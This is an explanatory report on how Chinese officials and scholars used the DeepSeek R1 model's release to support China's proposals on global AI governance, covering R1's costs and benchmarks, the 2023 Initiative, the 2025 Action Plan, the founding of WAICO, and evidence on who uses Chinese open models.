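# How Chinese officials and scholars used DeepSeek to support China's approach to AI governance

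## What was DeepSeek R1, and what had China already proposed on AI governance?

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It roughly matched the best American reasoning model then on sale in mathematics and coding, at a small fraction of the price, and anyone could download it. Chinese officials, state media and policy scholars later cited R1 to support China's positions on global AI governance. They held that countries should share the technology widely, that developing countries should help write its rules, and that the United States was wrong to impose export controls, which since October 2022 have limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Many added that R1 showed the controls were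 futile. How well R1 supports these positions depends on what DeepSeek achieved and what China had already proposed.

### The model and its makers

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, started DeepSeek in 2023. His fund, High-Flyer, uses AI to predict markets, and *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reports that he was buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021. Nover reported for GZERO Media that in early 2025 Liang was turning away outside investors, including the technology groups Tencent and Alibaba, and effectively controlled DeepSeek through High-Flyer. R1 therefore came from a private company funded by a hedge fund. According to Sacra, a firm that compiles data on private companies, DeepSeek first took outside funding in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from investors that included China's national AI fund.

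R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own or rented machines and train it further for a particular use. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek (2025) advertised in its release note, lets them sell the result. DeepSeek also permitted distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, and had already used it to make six smaller models that need far less hardware than R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

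DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so a user can run and alter R1 but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. The term "fully open-source", which DeepSeek used for its release and Chinese sources generally use, is therefore too generous. Liang gave his own reasons for openness in interviews with the Chinese outlet Waves, describing open source as a matter of culture more than of business and adding that "a company that does this will have soft power." Reuters quoted the interviews in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a profile carried by Fidelity.

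R1's reasoning ability came from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model the company had finished in late 2024, and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model made sixteen attempts at each problem. A program scored them, and the training algorithm made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers supplied no worked examples at this stage. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The output of this first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the team added fine-tuning on cleaner examples and further reinforcement learning to produce R1.

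DeepSeek compared R1 with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. R1 scored slightly higher on two sets of competition math problems, AIME (79.8% to 79.2%) and MATH-500 (97.3% to 96.4%). OpenAI's model led on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (47.0% to 30.1%). The research group Epoch AI found o1 ahead on six of the eleven benchmarks that had scores for both models.

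DeepSeek made these comparisons itself. It copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use o1 from mainland China. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was still somewhat better overall, since laboratories tend to publish results that make their models look good. R1 did get some outside support from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Within a week of its release, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model, after the site adjusted for differences in style.

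R1 was, however, about 27 times cheaper than o1. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $2.19 per million of output, while o1 cost $15 and $60. Epoch AI judged that most of the difference came from OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost, so R1 was not 27 times more efficient. Open weights also held R1's price down. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, points out that when any company can serve a model, its price cannot rise far above the cost of renting the chips.

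### What the training figures count

People often quote one of two sums as the cost of R1. The better known, about $5.6 million, is for the final training run of V3, the model on which R1 builds, rather than for R1 itself. DeepSeek gave that figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a month before R1 came out. The other, $294,000, covers the additional training that turned the base model into R1. DeepSeek disclosed it only in September 2025, in material accompanying the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

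DeepSeek calculated both by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Training stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
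| R1: creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training of the final model | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Together they come to about $5.9 million of computing time. DeepSeek stated that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", the trial runs in which engineers change one component to see what it contributes. The figure also excludes salaries, overheads and the price of buying the chips, which the calculation treats as rented. The $294,000 excludes V3 itself and the preparatory experiments that the team ran on a smaller model with a different chip, the A100. Neither figure measures what it would cost to set up a company that could make R1.

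The figures look sound for the costs they cover. Epoch AI checked the larger one by estimating the computation required. Training a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token on 14.8 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3 × 10²⁴. To do that in the reported hours, the chips had to run at only about 23% of their theoretical maximum, which is an ordinary rate. A suspiciously low cost would have implied a much higher one. For the reasoning stage, Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million before DeepSeek published its lower number. Taboga notes that the costs were mostly self-reported and that later analyses questioned them.

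The cost gap with American models remains large even when only computing costs are compared. Taboga cites Stanford AI Index estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Training methods had improved a good deal since GPT-4, which explains part of the gap.

Press reports were less careful about costs. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, wrote in Fortune that DeepSeek had developed its new model for under $6 million, some 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost to develop. This compares the cost of computing time for one training run of a base model with another company's total development cost. Investors similarly concluded that if a leading model needed so little computing, technology companies were planning to buy too many chips. On Monday 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost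 almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, according to a CNBC report that NBC DFW carried as *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The weekend before, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

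Some analysts immediately thought investors were wrong to sell. Those at the investment bank Cantor argued that cheaper AI would increase the industry's demand for computing, and they recommended buying Nvidia. Taboga finds that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1, which fits Cantor's view better than the sellers'. He also warns against treating the price falls as an estimate of R1's effect, since companies were reporting their earnings in the same days. The crash is good evidence that R1 surprised investors, but poor evidence of how far DeepSeek had caught up.

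### China's proposals before R1

By then China had for fifteen months been promoting its own programme for AI governance. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Days later, China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations sent the text to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023*.

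The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called for testing according to levels of risk, protection of personal data, safeguards against discrimination, and human control over AI at all times. Any government could have made these requests, but the passages on access to the technology were more distinctive. China declared that all countries, whatever their size or "social system", have equal rights to develop and use AI, and called for making AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms". It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and the disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". China named no country in these passages, but the US had introduced its chip controls a year earlier. China also asked for a greater voice for developing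 countries and supported talks on an international AI institution within the UN framework.

In 2024 the argument moved to the UN General Assembly, which adopted two resolutions on AI, both without a vote. The United States proposed the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It passed in March with the backing of more than 120 other states, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China proposed the second, which passed on 1 July, on capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the infrastructure, skills and data to build, use and regulate AI. In *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the UN General Assembly resolved to narrow the AI divide between and within countries, and encouraged richer states to provide training, joint research and technology "on mutually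 agreed terms".

The July resolution is much milder than the Initiative. It replaces the phrase about unilateral coercive measures with a general concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI's development. The Assembly also noted "the potential risks" of open-source software and open models along with the benefits. The resolution covers only non-military AI and reaffirms the American resolution of March. China had thus won wide agreement that poorer countries need help with AI, but not that export controls are illegitimate or that developers ought to release their most capable models.

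In September 2024, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a UN meeting on capacity building. In his speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) said China would take ten actions for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, among which China counts itself. He spoke of cooperation on infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training, data in more languages, and safety testing. He also promised to help build open-source communities "in a responsible manner". Most of this expressed readiness to cooperate, and the only target with a number and a date was ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025.

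Wang's speech also contains the clearest statement of what China means by "governance". He listed ethics, safety, standards, capacity building and institutions as parts of one subject, and rejected any "biased or selective approach" that would address only some of them. Readers used to Western debates may think of AI governance more narrowly, as mainly preventing harm through tests, licences and limits on dangerous uses. Under Wang's definition, a training course for Zambian officials and a dispute over chip sales both count as AI governance. R1 was relevant to governance in this sense because it was cheap and downloadable, which changed who could obtain a capable AI system, and China had already defined access as part of the subject.

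### Two meanings of "China's approach"

The phrase "China's approach to AI governance" can refer to the international proposals just described or to China's domestic regulation. Wang mentioned domestic regulation in one sentence, when he told the UN that China was improving its laws and keeping AI under human control. Nearly all the rest of his speech was about relations between states, as is most of the later commentary on DeepSeek.

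Writers need to distinguish the Initiative from China's domestic rules, because R1 relates to them differently. Anyone may download R1, which clearly connects it to the Initiative's call to share AI under open-source terms. Crediting the domestic rules with R1 would require evidence that they helped DeepSeek, or at least held it back less than other countries' rules would have. R1's benchmark scores and prices don't provide that evidence. The Initiative also doesn't by itself explain why DeepSeek published the weights, a choice that Liang attributed to culture.

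### What vindication would require

An event vindicates a position when it shows that the people who held it were right. They must have made the claim before the event, and rivals must have disputed it. The event must also support the claim, meaning that the event would have been surprising if the claim were false.

The Initiative, the resolution and the capacity-building plan all came before R1's release in January 2025, so R1 could serve as evidence for them but was not their origin. The proposals of July 2025 came after it. One of these, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as an "international public good", an official Chinese term for something whose benefits should be open to all countries.

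Some of the broadest claims were not in dispute, so R1 could not settle any disagreement about them. No state called for a vote against helping developing countries with AI, and the American resolution of March 2024 also mentioned sustainable development for all. The disagreements were over export controls and how freely developers should release powerful models.

Many of China's positions are also claims about what is fair, which a product launch cannot confirm. Whether developing countries deserve a say in the rules does not depend on R1's success. But R1 can weaken practical objections, such as the claim that sharing models of this quality was unrealistic because only a few rich American companies could ever supply them.

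The claim that export controls are futile has a different weakness: China did not make it in these documents. In the Initiative, China objected to barriers as unjust and disruptive but did not predict that they would fail. If anything, the July resolution's concern that wrongful actions "could hinder" AI's development implies that such barriers work. The closest thing to a forecast came from Liang, who said before R1 existed, "Even if OpenAI is closed-source, it cannot stop others from catching up." He was talking about secrecy rather than chips.

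## What did Chinese officials say about DeepSeek, and did their 2025 proposals rest on it?

In February and March 2025, at least three Chinese officials answered questions about DeepSeek, and each then turned to China's positions on AI governance. China did not make that connection in its main proposals in July. The Global AI Governance Action Plan never mentions DeepSeek, and most of its content has a precedent from before R1.

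### Answers to questions about DeepSeek

On 10 February Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered a question about the worldwide attention to DeepSeek's performance and low training costs. According to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025), he said that China advocated open-source AI to make AI services more accessible and was helping developing countries with capacity building. He also objected to "overstretching" the concept of national security and to politicising trade and technology. As reported, he alluded to DeepSeek only in a pun, inviting other countries to join China in "seeking deep". That translation comes from *China stands ready to enhance exchange and cooperation on AI* (2025), a report by CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm.

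Some governments had already restricted DeepSeek by then. Italy's data protection authority ordered the app blocked at the end of January, and Australia banned it from government devices in early February. Guo's complaint about national security fits these bans, but he was answering a question that was not about them. Chinese officials also use the phrase widely. When Xi Jinping applied it to AI in 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) called it "a longstanding Chinese complaint".

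Lou Qinjian, spokesman for the 2025 session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, came closer to addressing the worries behind the bans. CGTN's *NPC spokesperson explains how China ensures data privacy, security* (2025) reports that on 4 March he took a question about DeepSeek's popularity and concerns over the use of AI. He said that China protects data privacy by law, and he too opposed overstretching national security.

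Lou then gave the clearest example of an official citing DeepSeek in support of China's approach. *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach* (Fan, 2025) quotes him as saying that breakthroughs by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies "fully demonstrate" that this approach is "the right choice". He said DeepSeek's open-source path had helped AI spread around the world and had "contributed China's wisdom". Lou was crediting the country with a choice that a private company made. At the same news conference, he promoted the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as a way to stop innovation from becoming a game for rich countries. CGTN also wrote in its report that DeepSeek had got around the need for high-end chips, but it was not quoting Lou on that point.

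Three days later the foreign minister, Wang Yi, held his annual press conference. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the transcript as *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025). CGTN's reporter praised DeepSeek's "impressive emergence" and asked about competition with the United States in science and technology. Wang listed national achievements, starting with the atomic bomb, continuing through satellites, space missions and 5G, and ending with DeepSeek. He said that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough", and that "small yard, high fence", the US government's term for its policy of tightly guarding a few technologies, could not suppress innovation.

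Wang then said that science and technology should benefit everyone. He cited the 2023 Initiative, the 2024 capacity-building plan and a proposal on open science that China had made with Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. But he never mentioned that DeepSeek had published R1's weights, which was the strongest link between the company and the policies he listed. He treated DeepSeek mainly as proof of national resilience, while Lou argued from its openness.

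All three mentioned DeepSeek only in reply to journalists, one of whom worked for a state broadcaster. In July, Chinese officials could choose their own examples.

### Li Qiang's speech and the Action Plan

Li Qiang, China's premier, opened the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai, on 26 July 2025. *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), published by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, lists his three suggestions: universal access to AI, more cooperation on innovation, and joint governance. On access, he offered to share China's experience and products with other countries, especially those in the Global South. On innovation, he offered joint research and said China would be more open in sharing open-source technology, according to Wang and Gong's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*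 (2025). On governance, he wanted a global framework of rules with broad consensus and proposed a new international organization to promote cooperation.

*China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports that Li also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Lou had used almost the same image in March when explaining the 2023 Initiative. *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025), published in China Daily, also presents the speech alongside the Initiative and the 2024 capacity-building plan. Neither Cao's report nor Xinhua's English one names DeepSeek. Both are summaries, so Li may have mentioned the company in a passage they left out, but he evidently did not build his case on it.

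The conference issued the Action Plan on the same day. Its 13 points are all appeals, and no country took on an obligation by attending. In the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, four points are most relevant to DeepSeek.

Point 4, on infrastructure, calls for faster construction of clean power, networks and data centres, common standards for computing power, and help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Downloadable weights meet only part of this need, because a country without data centres still has to rent machines abroad to run a large model.

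Point 5 of the plan is the closest to what DeepSeek did. It calls for cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms for them, and the sharing of technical documentation, so that more people can develop and use AI. But it also asks for a compliance system and safety guidelines for open-source work, and it limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. The plan doesn't define "non-sensitive", so a government could accept all of point 5 and still forbid a company to publish its best model.

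Under point 11, the United Nations is the main channel for digital governance. The plan supports a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, both of which grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. Under point 12, the leading AI countries would help others through joint laboratories, training, shared datasets, mutual recognition of safety assessments, and events that match AI suppliers with buyers.

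The plan names no companies, so its omission of DeepSeek is weak evidence that DeepSeek had no influence. Comparing these points with China's earlier documents is a better test.

| Subject | China's position before R1 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | AI technologies available "under open-source terms" (2023); open-source communities built "in a responsible manner" (2024) | Cross-border communities and platforms, with safety guidelines and an exception for sensitive technology |
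| Help for developing countries | Infrastructure, training, data and safety testing (2024) | Much the same list, with joint laboratories and events for suppliers and buyers |
| International institutions | Talks on an AI institution within the UN framework (2023) | Support for two UN bodies; a separate organization proposed by Li |
| Barriers to technology | Opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" (2023) | A call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" |

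Chinese officials could have drafted nearly all of the plan in December 2024. Wang had used DeepSeek most forcefully in March when discussing export controls, but the plan is milder on them than the 2023 Initiative, presumably because its sponsors wanted as many countries as possible to accept it. Point 7 comes closest to DeepSeek's reputation for doing more with less. It favours efficient algorithms and "resource-saving" ways of developing AI, but its stated purpose is to save energy and water.

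R1 may still have affected the proposals in a way that comparing texts cannot reveal. An offer to share open-source technology is more appealing when foreign governments have seen a product they want, and by July they had. That would explain some of Li's confidence, though there is no evidence of this link in the plan or the reports of his speech.

### How the press supplied the link

Two weeks after the conference, China Daily published a commentary on the plan by Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University's China Institute. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025) never mentions DeepSeek, but China Daily illustrated it with a photograph of the company's logo taken on 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares crashed. Such coverage could easily have led readers to think that the plan was about DeepSeek. Liu argues that the plan moves AI governance away from technology and towards development, and he praises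 its open-source communities as a route for poorer countries into AI innovation. Near the end he writes that AI "is not measured by the sophistication of its chips", which sounds like a reference to R1 when read under that picture.

Foreign newspapers also mentioned DeepSeek when covering Li's speech. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* said, as background, that DeepSeek had matched top American systems with less powerful chips.

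Other Chinese commentary on the conference used different examples or none. Xinhua's *Bridging global intelligence divide* (2025), a long feature on how Chinese companies were sharing AI with the world, describes a multilingual model from iFLYTEK, Baidu's open-source software, and a car-wheel factory in Morocco, but doesn't mention DeepSeek, the Chinese company with the best-known open model. *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (He, 2025), a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, praises "open-source large models" in general and names no developer. *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* ("China's vision for global AI governance"), by Wang and Zhang (2025) of Peking University, presents China's proposals as an answer to the Global South's calls for a fair technological order. The article's opening summary doesn't mention DeepSeek either.

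In March, Lou had used DeepSeek to argue for the policy. By the summer, Chinese writers were mostly defending the policy on its own and also mentioning companies that were exhibiting in Shanghai. The July proposals were therefore not a campaign built around DeepSeek.

### From proposal to founding agreement

The only substantial new proposal in July 2025 was Li's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Early descriptions of it were vague. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization'* listed training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models. For almost a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In June 2026 CGTN (2026) reported that China was speeding up the work, which it called a response to the Global South.

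Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in the city, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not a UN body. China had moved some way from its position in 2023, when it supported talks on an institution within the UN framework.

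Sun and Zhou (2026), writing for Xinhua in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, say WAICO will have three main tasks. The first is capacity building through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is to match countries' needs with suppliers and encourage members to build open-source projects together. The third is to support the UN's role and work towards fairer global governance. They add that membership will not affect a country's dealings with others or place "unnecessary" restrictions on its AI development. On this description, WAICO is a forum and a channel for aid and trade, with no evident power to inspect models or order anyone to share one.

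Ten of the founders are African and twelve are Asian, according to TNW, which cites Reuters. The Asian founders include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Russia, Belarus and Serbia signed from Europe, and Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela from Latin America. Brazil's government gave reasons close to China's in a statement reported in bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). It wanted to narrow gaps in access and do joint scientific work, including on open-source systems.

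The United States did not join WAICO, and Reuters' list includes no member of the European Union. Washington had its own rival text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which it had signed with 35 countries the month before. Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups, according to a person familiar with the Trump administration's position, whom bne IntelliNews cites through Reuters. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains with countries such as Japan, Britain and India. His explanation treats WAICO as a response to American diplomacy and does not depend on DeepSeek.

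Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the signed WAICO agreement on 6 November, in a decision printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify it, and still spoke of preparations to set up the organization. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Going into December 2026, WAICO had a headquarters city and a growing list of members, but no work of its own to judge it by.

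### Xi and Guterres on open source

Xi addressed the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. According to the official account, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called for countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and described WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. The training offer is much larger than the ten workshops Wang promised in 2024, but it comes to only about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world.

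The official account doesn't name DeepSeek, but Ng and Chan used it as their example of Chinese open models that appeal to developing countries because they cost less. By then DeepSeek was one of several such companies. Another, Moonshot, released its Kimi K3 model during the conference, and a woman at its stand told the researcher Samm Sacks that this was "the next DeepSeek moment", as Sacks recounts in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference. DeepSeek had become the standard for a Chinese success, but the policy argument now rested on a whole group of models. Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had made that argument the week before at a UN summit in Geneva, where they presented open-source models as a development tool for poorer countries.

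The most valuable endorsement came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who spoke at the same ceremony. Guterres (2026) said in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* that developing countries need open models they can adapt, along with affordable computing power and training. He added that "the open source strategy of China is an enormous global success." He was a guest of the Chinese government and offered no figures, but he chose to praise something specific that other countries could see and use. He called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, so his account of its origins also leaves out DeepSeek.

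The Chinese state press slightly overstated Guterres's support for WAICO in this speech. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report on WAICO's founding, quotes him as saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table," but omits his next sentence, which said that the table "has now been built" through the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres welcomed WAICO, but he meant the UN's forum as the one for all countries.

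### Doubts about reach and equality

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, saw WAICO as a serious bid to compete with the United States. Writing in the DigiChina collection, she thought its offer was more attractive than most, since many governments cannot afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules that others wrote. But she noted that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organizations had seen little success, and said she would remain unconvinced until a broader range of countries signed. The nine that have joined since the ceremony broaden the membership only partly. Vietnam and Georgia add some variety, but none of the eight that signed in late July is a rich democracy or a leading developer of AI.

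Schaefer also read the open-source policy less generously. Cheap Chinese models are popular abroad, and few American competitors are both cheap and open, which gives China a chance to make other countries depend on its technology. She sees WAICO as partly a channel for this. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, agreed that China hopes to create markets by getting others to adopt its models. He told Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, that China's biggest structural disadvantage was a lack of trust in the Global North. A commercial motive fits poorly with describing the models as public goods, though it doesn't make them less useful to a ministry in Togo.

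Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted China's promise of equality. She accepted that its offers would carry weight in countries without leading AI laboratories, which is most of the world. But she found China's claim to belong to the developing world harder to believe as its economic power grew, and she was not convinced by the documents that Beijing would put diversity and equality above its political preferences. She gave the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters to depend less on Chinese models. Xi had said that AI should not erode the cultural uniqueness of other nations, but Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's project.

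Taiwan is an extreme case because China claims it as its own territory, but her doubt also applies to WAICO's members. Anyone will be able to count the training places and weather-warning systems by 2031, but Sun and Zhou describe no procedure in their account of the agreement for a smaller member to complain that China had treated it unequally.

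## Does DeepSeek show that advanced AI can be shared widely and safely?

DeepSeek gave away R1, a model nearly as good as the best then on sale. Chinese scholars concluded from this that poorer countries can now share in advanced AI, and that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can find a model's faults. The evidence since then partly supports the first conclusion but only weakly supports the second. In October 2026, China itself proposed controls on the technology its AI companies send abroad.

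### The argument from access

Within three weeks of R1's release, Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law said that DeepSeek embodied two principles of Xi's 2023 Initiative, human-centred technology and shared benefits (Global Times, *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris*, 2025). She also said that open models let technologically weaker countries in the Global South use good AI freely. Xue Lan, who directs an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that DeepSeek had lowered the financial barriers to AI and broken the monopoly of a few large companies.

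The fullest version came in May from a scholar at the China Institute of International Studies. Zhang Weiwei (2025), in *DeepSeek reflects China's vision for inclusive growth*, a commentary for China Daily, argued in three steps:

1. R1 is cheap, and anyone may use and modify it.
2. Cheap, open models let countries that cannot build their own use AI and adapt it to their needs.
3. AI can therefore be a resource for all countries, as China proposed in its 2024 UN resolution and capacity-building plan.

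The first step is sound, given R1's price and permissive licence. Zhang Weiwei adds that DeepSeek later published some of its tools for running models efficiently, which helps other developers cut costs.

By 2026 the argument no longer depended on DeepSeek, although DeepSeek was still central to *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), written for a think-tank programme of China's World Internet Conference. They call for a "DeepSeek pathway" of open, efficient, low-cost models that would turn AI into "intelligent public goods". In *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), a report on the year since the Action Plan, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University credit R1 with offering a new technical path, but draw most of their examples from other companies. Xue and Chen (2026), in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding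 the Supply of International Public Goods*, make much the same case in the People's Daily without mentioning DeepSeek. Their example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that they call the largest open model in the world.

### Who uses Chinese open models

The second step needs evidence that people in poorer countries use these models. Most available figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief, collects several of them. *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation* (Yu, 2025), an opinion article in China's Science and Technology Daily, gives an early count for R1.

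| Measure | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of R1 and models adapted from it | To February 2025 | Over 10 million | Yu |
| Share of all Hugging Face downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | Chinese developers 17.1%, American 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Share of newly published adapted models that build on Chinese ones | September 2025 | 63% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
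| Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models | To February 2026 | Over 1 billion | Yao and colleagues |
| Downloads of all Chinese open models | To August 2026 | Over 10 billion | Xue and Chen |

These figures show that developers took up Chinese models very quickly, but not where those developers live, and one company can download a model many times. As Meinhardt and colleagues point out, nobody knows exactly how widely these models are used, because anyone with enough computing power can run an open model privately. Xue and Chen do not explain how they arrived at ten billion.

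Quality explains much of the demand. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 open models from five Chinese laboratories that ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena. By March 2026, the best American model, open or closed, led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Yao and colleagues cite.

Individual cases are better evidence for the second step. Yao and colleagues describe Sunflower, which a Ugandan team built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 to handle 31 of the country's languages. NurAI, a Malaysian model, was adapted from Chinese open models to give advice that complies with Islamic law. Yu reports that the Indonesian education company Ruangguru used DeepSeek to improve a tutoring chatbot. The chatbot could previously retain only two or three paragraphs of a pupil's work, and DeepSeek was cheap enough for it to retain more.

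Developers could already adapt other companies' models before DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba had long been developing Qwen, and Meta's open Llama models were available earlier still. R1 probably did encourage other companies to release more open models. Baidu, whose chief executive had praised closed models, released some of its own openly in June 2025. In August, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models in nearly six years. Meinhardt and colleagues think that DeepSeek and the Chinese releases that followed did much to make Americans accept the risks of openness.

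### What a free model still costs

Although R1 is open, running the full model requires a powerful computer. According to a count cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), only 39 countries have public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres where companies rent out computing power. Only 30 have regions with GPUs, the chips that large models require. China and the United States together have 49 of these GPU regions, and the rest of the world has 52.

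Countries without such chips can download smaller models, which run on ordinary servers. DeepSeek released six small models alongside R1, and Singapore's national AI programme has adapted a Qwen model that runs on consumer hardware. But small models are usually less capable, so the countries with the least computing power get weaker AI. Falling costs will help. Gomes notes that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years, but that training a new model remains out of reach for most countries.

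Using a model can also cost more in some languages. Companies usually charge by the token, and Yao and colleagues explain that models trained mainly on English break Thai, Swahili or Amharic words into many more tokens. The same sentence can cost several times as much as in English. A team that runs an open model itself avoids this charge, but its computers still have to process the extra tokens.

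Fang and colleagues are enthusiastic about DeepSeek, but they concede that the bottleneck for most developing countries is often "whether there is organizational capacity to turn models into services". A health ministry, for example, needs engineers, local data and a reliable network before it can use a downloaded model. Xue and Chen note that nearly 2.6 billion people were still offline at the end of 2024.

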